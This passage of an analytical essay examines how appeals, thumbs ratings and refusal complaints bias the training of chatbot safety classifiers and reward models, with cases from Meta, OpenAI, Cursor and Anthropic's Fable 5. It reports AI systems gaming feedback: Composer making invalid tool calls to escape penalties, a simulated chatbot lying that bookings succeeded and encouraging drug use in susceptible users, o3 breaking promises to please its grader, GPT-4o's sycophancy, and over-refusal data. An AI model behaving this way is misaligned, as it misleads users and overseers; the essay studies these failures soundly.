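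Platforms also influence which cases the Appeals Centre can examine. In about two-thirds of its decisions on removed posts, the platform did not supply the post, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Across all types of dispute, default rulings made up 72% of more than 10,200 decisions. Counting them as ordinary reversals would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. They are useless as training labels because nobody at the Centre judged the content.

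Disputes about posts that platforms left up show that some false negatives are challenged, even if the poster has no reason to object. Three civil society groups, including digiQ, brought more than 1,000 of the cases that the Centre examined, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. These groups were looking for hate speech, which accounted for about two-thirds of all the examined cases about posts left up. Training on these cases could improve a classifier's detection of hate speech in Slovak and Polish, but would help much less with scams, which accounted for only 45 cases. The groups could also see the posts they complained about, whereas they could not see a private chatbot conversation.

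### Why appeals are still worth having

An appeal can help the person who makes it even if it is useless as a sample. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account over a post it treated as hate speech. The Appeals Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike against the account. The Centre's decisions are not binding, so such remedies depend on the platform's cooperation. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions about the three groups' complaints.

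As with Medicare denials, the number of reversals is a minimum count of the platform's errors, at least by its own standards. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats a reversal as the platform's admission that it decided wrongly, rather than as independent proof.

Complaints can also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for. In a 2017 example from TSPA, Reddit users collected YouTube videos that showed children's characters in violent and sexual scenes. Several people said they had already reported Toy Freaks, then one of YouTube's 100 most-viewed channels, without result. After press coverage, YouTube removed the channel, took down similar material and announced that it would add reviewers and automation. The complaints exposed the problem even though they didn't come from a random sample of viewers.

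A random audit could easily miss a rare problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes a certain kind of post about cancer surgery, and that these posts make up 1 in 10,000 of its removals. An audit of 250 removals, about the size of the Medicare one, would have a 2.5% chance of including one. But if the platform removes a million posts, 100 people will have lost a post this way, and any of them might complain. Once one does, staff can search for similar removals and restore the posts of people who never appealed.

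## User ratings and the reward models trained on them

Most chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, which people can use even when the system hasn't blocked anything. Few people use them, so ratings, like appeals, are unrepresentative. Ratings can also have wider effects than appeals. A safety classifier trained on appeals changes what the system blocks, while a reward model trained on ratings changes how the chatbot writes its answers, including the ones users will rate next.

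### How a rating changes the model

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on users' reactions. Users could hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart. The training had four steps:

1. The researchers collected a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labelled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so they oversampled those until they made up 10% of the data.
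2. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and an update made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the best one. A penalty stopped it from drifting too far from its original behaviour.
4. The researchers combined this with two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, based on the judgements of trained annotators. These had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the chatbot.

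The first step treats a missing heart as a negative rating. If users like half of all answers but give a heart to only 1 in 1,000, then 499 of every 500 answers they like get the same label as the ones they dislike.

The reward model therefore learned what makes people press the heart, and quality is only part of that. Hearts were common in companionable chats and often came at the end of a conversation. Answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live test, the version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none (about 1,280 per million answers, compared with 1,000). It also used "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, and repeatedly said goodbye to one user who was typing gibberish. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a lower weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score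 fell by 4%.

Meta's reward model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it gave low scores to some correct refusals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

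OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An added reward can do this even if the original one stays the same. Suppose a user asks about putting all his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the ratings reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.70 to 0.58. If that weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely.

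OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results on fixed sets of prompts were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

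The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward. An answer that pleases people in the moment scores well on both the test and the reward. Lenders make a similar mistake when they test a scorecard only on borrowers they accepted using it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company also said it would test for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results were good.

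Another of its plans was an optional early test for users who want to give feedback, who would again be a self-selected group.

### Good answers or willing raters?

Even if a chatbot never influenced its users, the number of ratings would not reveal how good its answers were. Three unknown quantities produce the ratings:

- q is the share of answers that satisfy the user.
- u is the share of satisfied users who press thumbs-up.
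- d is the share of dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down.

The company sees only two numbers:

thumbs-up per answer = q × u

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × d

Suppose 1,000 answers receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. All three of these chatbots would produce exactly those ratings:

| Satisfying answers (q) | Satisfied users who rate (u) | Dissatisfied users who rate (d) | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
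|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 800 × 5% = 40 | 200 × 30% = 60 |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 400 × 10% = 40 | 600 × 10% = 60 |
| 20% | 20% | 7.5% | 200 × 20% = 40 | 800 × 7.5% = 60 |

As with appeals, more data of the same kind would not help, because the company has two equations and three unknowns. It needs some outside knowledge of how people rate. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

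q/(1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (d/u)

If the company knew that dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to rate, the right-hand side would be 40/60 × 2.5, or about 1.67, and q would be 62.5%. But an error in that ratio can change q substantially. A ratio of 1.5 would give a q of 50%, and a ratio of 6 would give 80%.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, tests how well such outside knowledge works. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four AI answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped those that fit none, which were about half. This left 10,232 answers, about 62% of them good.

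They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some answers. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users gave a rating. Dissatisfied users were more likely to rate, by a factor that varied between topics up to a fixed maximum. The table shows each method's error in estimating overall quality, in percentage points.

| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied rating rates | Simple average of ratings | Reweighting by topic | Model without prior knowledge | Model with prior knowledge |
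|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the simple average as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in its results start at 2.5 points. Reweighting by topic corrects for people rating some topics more often than others, but not for satisfied and dissatisfied users rating at different rates within a topic.

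The models in the last two columns have the same structure and estimate q, u and d separately for each topic. The one with prior knowledge starts by roughly assuming that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. This kept its error between 4 and 13 points. At a maximum ratio of 10, the models without prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the prior knowledge was wrong and the simple average did better.

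The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times at a maximum ratio of 10. The informed model's 95% interval included the true quality every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide. A simpler model, which assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, gave intervals about 6 points wide that never included the true quality.

These results probably overstate how well the informed model would perform in practice, because the 7% it assumed was also the average rate in the simulation. A real company would have to get its assumptions from somewhere else. The researchers suggest using the rating counts and supposing, as a shortcut, that about half of all answers are good. With 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, this gives u = 8% and d/u = 1.5. But whatever the counts, if the company puts either number back into the equations, it gets q = 50%, which is what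 it assumed.

Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their method isn't circular, because it allows a range around each assumption wide enough to cover any plausible level of quality. This is a good reason to trust the wide interval, but not its midpoint. The method may be more useful for tracking changes. If a company sets the assumptions once and people's rating habits stay the same, a rise in the estimate means the answers have improved. That condition would fail if, for example, the chatbot said goodbye more often to get more hearts.

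### Guessing why a user did nothing

A company that trains a reward model needs a label for each answer as well as an overall average. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method called ImplicitRM for the hardest version of this problem, in which the only feedback is positive. Its main example is copying an answer. The method treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

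Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that, and Y is 1 if the user copies the answer. Y is 1 only when Y* and T are both 1, so the other three combinations of Y* and T look identical in the data.

| | Disposed to act (T = 1) | Not disposed to act (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer (Y* = 1) | Copy | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer (Y* = 0) | No copy | No copy |

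ImplicitRM trains two predictors together. One estimates y, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is disposed to act. A copied answer counts as fully liked. An uncopied one counts as partly liked, with a weight of

w = y(1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

If a user doesn't copy an answer, the chance that they liked it anyway depends on how often users copy answers they like. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a user likes an answer, and users never copy answers they dislike. If the user asked for code, the chance that they would copy an answer they liked might be 90%, and the missing copy lowers the estimate to 13%. If the user was just chatting, that chance might be 5%, and the estimate falls only to 59%.

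The training objective for the first predictor is to minimise the average of

−w × log(y) − (1 − w) × log(1 − y)

with w = 1 for copied answers. This pulls each prediction y towards its weight w. A similar objective trains the second predictor, and the method then recalculates the weights and repeats.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known ratings and hid some of the positive ratings. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

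| Dataset | Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

A chatbot trained with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward model from ImplicitRM gave safe answers to 92.6% of the adversarial prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 83.8% for a chatbot whose reward model had treated every uncopied answer as disliked.

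The paper proves that the objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one the company would use if it knew what every user thought. But the proof requires the weights to be correct already, and copying data alone can't ensure that. Thumbs ratings have the same problem, and copying provides even less data. Suppose users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer. They might like 60% of these answers and copy half of the ones they like, or they might like 30% and copy all of those. Under the first explanation, each uncopied answer has a weight of 43%, so the average weight is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43, or 60%, and training leaves the estimate at 60%. Under the second, uncopied answers have a weight of 0, so the average is 30%, and training leaves the estimate there.

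The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer is unrelated to whether they are inclined to act. But two people can request the same code for different reasons. A programmer with a deadline may like the code and copy it, while a student who wanted an explanation may do neither. The prompt and answer don't show which of them is asking.

The experiments didn't properly test whether ImplicitRM can work out why real users stay silent, because the researchers simulated which users act. They made acting more likely when the answer was good, which contradicts the assumption in the proof, and then hid or revealed positive feedback at random to reach a chosen total. The simulation ignored the topic of the conversation, even though the paper's reason for the method is that people copy factual answers more than small talk. The results do show that it helps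 to treat silence as uncertain.

### When the model shapes its own ratings

A lender's scorecard affects whose repayments the lender sees but can't persuade borrowers to repay, whereas a chatbot writes the answers its users rate. Training can therefore raise a chatbot's ratings by making its answers better (a higher q), by getting satisfied users to rate more often (a higher u), as Meta's goodbyes probably did, or by getting dissatisfied users to rate less often (a lower d). It can also make people satisfied with answers that are bad for them.

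*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that learned to avoid negative feedback. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, retrains the model, Composer, on users' reactions and sometimes releases a new version every five hours. Composer works through tool calls, which are commands to, for example, read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so the examples that would have counted against it were discarded.

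This can happen without the model planning it. When an attempt fails and gets a bad mark, training makes similar attempts less likely. Broken calls never got a bad mark, so over many updates they replaced attempts that did. Labels were then missing in the cases where the model did badly. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

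Researchers had seen more harmful behaviour in simulations before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the booking system returned an error when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and they gave their ratings before they could find out whether the booking had gone through, so the chatbot learned to tell them that it had succeeded.

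In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made just 2% of them susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The other 98% preferred a chatbot that didn't, so the model could earn the highest reward only by telling the two groups apart. It learned to do so from descriptions of the users' character, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the others sensible advice.

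The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference to the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when they were as much as 75% of the data. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model.

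The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers chose scenarios to bring out this kind of behaviour. The results show that a few susceptible users can be enough to produce it, but not how often it happens in a real product. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, including ones where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. The findings suggest that users can adopt such beliefs without realising it, in which case they are unlikely to give a thumbs-down. This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

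Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about real users. They argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick a model finds becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, where a bad edit often causes trouble soon afterwards. It is less convincing for personal advice, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

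In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether training can teach a model to pursue whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They studied OpenAI's o3 model at several points in one training run that included no safety training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers, so the researchers had to distinguish the two.

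Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by using a certain tool, which they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

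| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern also appeared with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, while its choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little.

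The grader in these documents was a program that checks code, so the study doesn't show that models trained on thumbs ratings learn to please raters in the same way. It also covers only one training run and mostly short coding tasks. But Højmark and colleagues found that a badly designed reward can strengthen the tendency. They tested two models that another group had trained on coding problems the models could pass by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model, but only from 2 to 15 in the second. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have picked up a broader habit of giving graders what they reward.

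## Refusals and safety classifiers in Claude Fable 5

Complaints about a safety classifier come mostly from people who wanted an answer from the chatbot and didn't get one, whereas people who rate a chatbot's answer have received one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well documented example, because during 2026 the company explained why it made the model's classifiers so strict, why it had hidden one restriction from users, and how it later loosened another.

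### A deliberately wide safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 had visible classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's outputs. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. Across all topics, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and mistaken blocks.

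Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the classifiers' strictness as a "safety margin". If requests are ordered from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, a classifier without a margin would start blocking where they become ambiguous. Anthropic's classifiers start earlier, at requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may only unlock requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it expected the extra blocks to frustrate people.

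The margin makes complaints harder to interpret. Suppose a student asks why some vaccines require chicken eggs, and the classifier blocks the question. A reviewer who considers only whether the question is harmless will call the block a mistake, but one who considers whether the classifier worked as designed will call it correct, because Anthropic meant to block questions that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls such blocks false positives, but retraining the classifier with every one labeled "allow" would gradually remove the margin, even if reviewers never misjudged a request.

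Anthropic's instructions to users also affect which complaints it receives. On the help page for the "Send feedback" option, it asks users to report a block if the request seems unrelated to the restricted topics, or if legitimate work in those areas "keeps getting blocked". Someone whose biology question is blocked once may not think this applies to them. On the same page, Anthropic tells users who switch back to Fable 5 that editing the earlier message often helps. If the edited message gets through, the user has little reason to report the original block.

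Some users can't tell what caused a block, so they don't know what to complain about. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

### A restriction that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard, for requests about building the most advanced AI models, such as designing the infrastructure that trains them. Fable 5 answered these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful and showed no notice. The original system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests), quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), listed methods that included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect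 about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

A user who got one of these weakened answers could still have pressed thumbs-down, but would have been rating what looked like a poor answer and couldn't have reported that a safeguard had misfired. A company that trained a reward model on such ratings would be correcting the wrong model. The safeguard would receive no appeals, because users wouldn't have known there was a decision to appeal. If appeals were its only source of labels, the propensity would be zero for everyone it restricted, rightly or wrongly.

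The protests began within hours of the release and centred on a paragraph in the 319-page system card, which disclosed a safeguard that the answers themselves did not reveal. The next day Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the safeguard visible. According to a note dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these requests now go to an Opus model, as they do in biology and cybersecurity.

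In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making it robust enough takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower and produce "very few false positives".

The first part of this argument describes a real drawback of allowing appeals. The same notice that informs an honest researcher of a block also alerts an attacker to try different wording. Outsiders can't easily check the second part. Users who can't see a restriction will file few complaints about it, whether it makes ten mistakes a day or ten thousand. After the change, complaints could rise just because users can now see the blocks.

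### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update to the biology classifier, which it had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The announcement describes the work in this order:

1. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content. They described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them.
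2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. They checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve either good or harmful ends.

In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to the less capable model) by about 85%. Fable 5 should now help with most questions about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted, so the request from the pharmacologist in the first section would probably still go to the less capable model.

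Appeals are not among the four steps. They may still have influenced the work, for example if staff used many reports about lab results to decide which harmless uses to describe. But the announcement describes training data that came from written rules, and staff can use rules to write examples of harmful requests that no user would appeal or report.

The 85% figure measures the drop in how often the model switches, not in how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the old version caused 10,000 fallbacks on some set of requests and the new version causes 1,500, so Fable 5 answers 8,500 more requests. All 8,500 can be harmless only if at least 85% of the original fallbacks were mistakes. This is plausible for a classifier that blocked nearly everything in biology, but confirming it would also require knowing what share of harmful requests each version catches, which the announcement doesn't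 report. The statement that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content allows for some misses.

Anthropic appears to estimate its errors by category. According to its help page, as of September 2026, it charges for some blocked requests in biology, distillation and AI development because its false positive rates are lowest in those areas. The page doesn't give the rates. If Anthropic ranked the categories using complaints alone, the ranking would have the same weakness as an insurer's overturn rate, since users in some fields may complain more than users in others.

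### What a complaint about a refusal reveals

The company needs to know how much a user's objection to a refusal raises the probability that the refusal was wrong. Appeals data from AI companies would be the best evidence. Researchers have instead studied the related question of how people react when a model refuses.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a model to recognise refusals, and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds, such as "I cannot help with that request", won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals because of a technical limit, such as having no access to current prices,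 won 16%.

Pasch then ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence and illegal activity. The tool left 70% of them unflagged. Many of the unflagged prompts were ambiguous or low-stakes, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games.

| Prompt that the model refused | Refusals | User preferred the refusal | User preferred the other answer | Tie |
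|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Users disliked refusals of unflagged prompts slightly more than refusals of flagged ones. Of all refused prompts, 70% were unflagged. Of the refusals that users voted against, about 1,022 followed unflagged prompts and 342 followed flagged ones, so 75% were unflagged. A vote against a refusal is therefore very weak evidence of whether the tool considered the prompt safe.

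Even this small difference may not come from users' judgement. If the other model was also more likely to refuse flagged prompts, users would more often have seen two refusals and voted for a tie. The moderation tool also makes mistakes, so an unflagged prompt isn't necessarily harmless. Appealing takes more effort than the single click needed to vote on Chatbot Arena, so people who appeal may be more certain that they are right. Pasch also notes that the site's users are self-selected.

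Users' intentions matter as well as their prompts, since a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 480 people, who each saw eight questions and imagined asking four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one. For a question about how to start a fire without matches, some participants imagined preparing for a camping trip, and others imagined planning to destroy evidence of a crime. Participants then read an answer that either complied fully or used one of four kinds of refusal, and rated their reaction on scales from 1 to 7.

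The motive explained about 0% of the variation in frustration and satisfaction. Whether the answer matched participants' expectations mattered most. This analysis also included participants' ratings of how far the chatbot should have complied given their motive, which could hide some of the motive's effect. But a separate analysis without those ratings gave a similar result for how ethically appropriate people found the answer. The type of answer explained 22% of the variation and the motive 0.04%.

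If malicious users are about as frustrated by a refusal as innocent ones, a frustrated message is poor evidence that the refusal was a mistake. But the participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in their roles. The study also measured how participants felt, not whether they complained. A real poisoner may be just as annoyed as a toxicologist but avoid appealing because an appeal would draw a reviewer's attention to the request.

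The wording of a refusal had a large effect on users' frustration, which averaged about 2.3 after a full answer and 5.2 after a blunt refusal. It averaged 3.4 after what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the useful details without saying so. They recommend this approach because it keeps users happier while withholding dangerous details. But it could also reduce complaints without making the decisions more accurate, because some wrongly restricted users might not realise that the chatbot had refused, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

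Other users may leave without complaining. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from the same website, now called LMArena, to model which prompts people enter and which answers they prefer. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often than open-source ones, which let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky prompts. Some of these people want something harmful, and others are researchers tired of being refused. When researchers switch to another model, fewer people are left to appeal wrong blocks. Kireyev and Vitorino studied market shares, so their results don't show how many people leave for each appeal a company receives.

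### How appeals loosen a classifier

The evidence doesn't establish who appeals more, so we can start by assuming that everyone appeals at the same rate. This removes the main bias in the Medicare and social media examples, but leaves another problem.

Suppose a biology classifier blocks 10,000 requests in a month, of which 9,000 are harmless and 1,000 are harmful. If 5% of users in each group appeal, reviewers receive 450 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones. They release all 450 harmless requests and wrongly release 10 of the 50 harmful ones. The company now has 460 "allow" labels, including 10 wrong ones, and 40 "block" labels.

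The table divides these invented numbers among three kinds of request. It also includes 200 harmful requests that the classifier failed to block.

| Requests | Total | Harmless | "Allow" labels | "Block" labels | "Allow" share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked health questions | 6,000 | 5,900 (98%) | 296 | 4 | 99% |
| Blocked coursework questions | 2,500 | 2,200 (88%) | 113 | 12 | 90.4% |
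| Blocked laboratory questions | 1,500 | 900 (60%) | 51 | 24 | 68% |
| All blocked requests | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 460 | 40 | 92% |
| Harmful requests let through | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A company might train only on reversals, because those are the mistakes it has found. It would then have 460 "allow" labels and no "block" labels. A classifier could match this data perfectly by never blocking anything. The company would be teaching the classifier to allow laboratory questions even though 40% of the blocked ones are harmful.

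Training on all reviewed appeals is better, because the 40 "block" labels give the classifier examples of disputed requests it should keep blocking. Suppose the company stops blocking any kind of request for which more than 90% of the labels are "allow". It then releases health and coursework questions and keeps blocking laboratory questions. Coursework questions exceed 90% only because reviewers wrongly released three harmful requests. Without those errors, 88% of their labels would have been "allow".

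If the same requests arrive the next month, the classifier lets through 8,500 that it used to block, of which 8,100 are harmless and 400 are harmful. The change is an improvement for the 8,100, but it raises the number of harmful requests that get through from 200 to 600. Nobody appeals those 600, so the fall in appeals from 500 to 75 makes the change look like an improvement overall.

The 85% cut in blocks in this hypothetical example happens to match the cut in Anthropic's August update. Anthropic did not use the example's rule, and it tested the new classifier on harmful content. The example shows why such a test is necessary, because blocks and appeals would have fallen by almost as much if all the newly allowed requests had been harmless.

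Neither training set contains any of the 200 harmful requests that the classifier originally let through, because only blocked users can appeal. Appeals can give the company a reason to stop or continue blocking something, but they can't directly show that it should start blocking something it now allows. The classifier therefore tends to allow more over time, and, as in predictive policing, each round of decisions shapes the data for the next.

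"Block" labels can also affect questions that nobody appealed, because the classifier generalises. If reviewers uphold a block on a question about growing a dangerous bacterium, the retrained classifier might also catch a similar question that it used to miss. This could slow the drift or occasionally reverse it, whereas training only on reversals has no such effect. But appeals wouldn't show the company whether the classifier had improved in this way, since the person who asked the missed question had no block to appeal.

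When everyone appeals at the same rate, the "allow" share of the labels is

e + (1 − e) × m

where e is the share of blocks that are wrong and m is the share of harmful appeals that reviewers wrongly release. In the example this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%. The appeal rate does not appear in the formula, so, as with the Medicare denials, more appeals alone would not change the mix.

The mix becomes more one-sided if people with harmful requests seldom appeal, as TSPA expects of blatant offenders. If only 1% of them appealed, reviewers would see 10 harmful requests and release 2, leaving the company with 452 "allow" labels and 8 "block" labels. Fewer of the "allow" labels would be wrong, but the classifier would have hardly any examples of what to keep blocking.

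A wide safety margin delays the damage because the first blocks removed are mostly mistakes. In the example, the company could release all the health questions and let through only 100 harmful requests and 5,900 harmless ones. A company that also records the blocks it upholds on appeal may get a warning as the margin shrinks. After it releases health and coursework questions, the overturn rate falls from 92% to 68%, a sign that a larger share of the remaining blocks are correct. A company that records only reversals would miss this warning.

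The overturn rate doesn't cover requests that the company has stopped blocking, and those can become more dangerous. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If these attackers found that coursework questions now got through, they could phrase their requests as coursework. The harmful share might then rise from 12% to 30% without any change in the appeals.

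This drift follows from assumptions about who appeals and how reviewers decide, not from measurements. A company could measure it by repeatedly retraining a copy of its classifier on appeals alone and testing each version on a fixed set of harmful requests.

### What pushes the other way

Companies also learn about harmful requests that their classifiers missed. Security researchers look for these failures and can report cases that an attacker would keep secret. In June 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic had already retrained a classifier after an outside report of a missed case, and the new version wrongly flagged harmless requests more often. Such reports can therefore make a classifier stricter, just as appeals can make it looser.

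The two kinds of feedback won't necessarily cancel out. Researchers may send a few detailed reports about cybersecurity while thousands of users complain about biology. The company might then become too strict in cybersecurity and too lenient in biology, even if its total number of blocks stayed the same.

Written rules counteract the bias more directly because they let a company decide how many harmful examples to include in its training data. If the company in the example added 460 harmful requests written by experts, the classifier could no longer succeed by allowing everything. But this would protect only against the kinds of harm the experts thought of.

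Anthropic could also get labels from stored traffic. Since the launch of Fable 5, it has required all traffic on models of this class, including that of business customers, to be retained for 30 days. It says the data will help it defend against new attacks and find false positives. It will not use the data to train new Claude models. Staff could search this traffic for wrong blocks that users never complained about and harmful requests that got through. But if they looked only at conversations that a classifier had flagged, they would still miss the harmful requests that no classifier had noticed.

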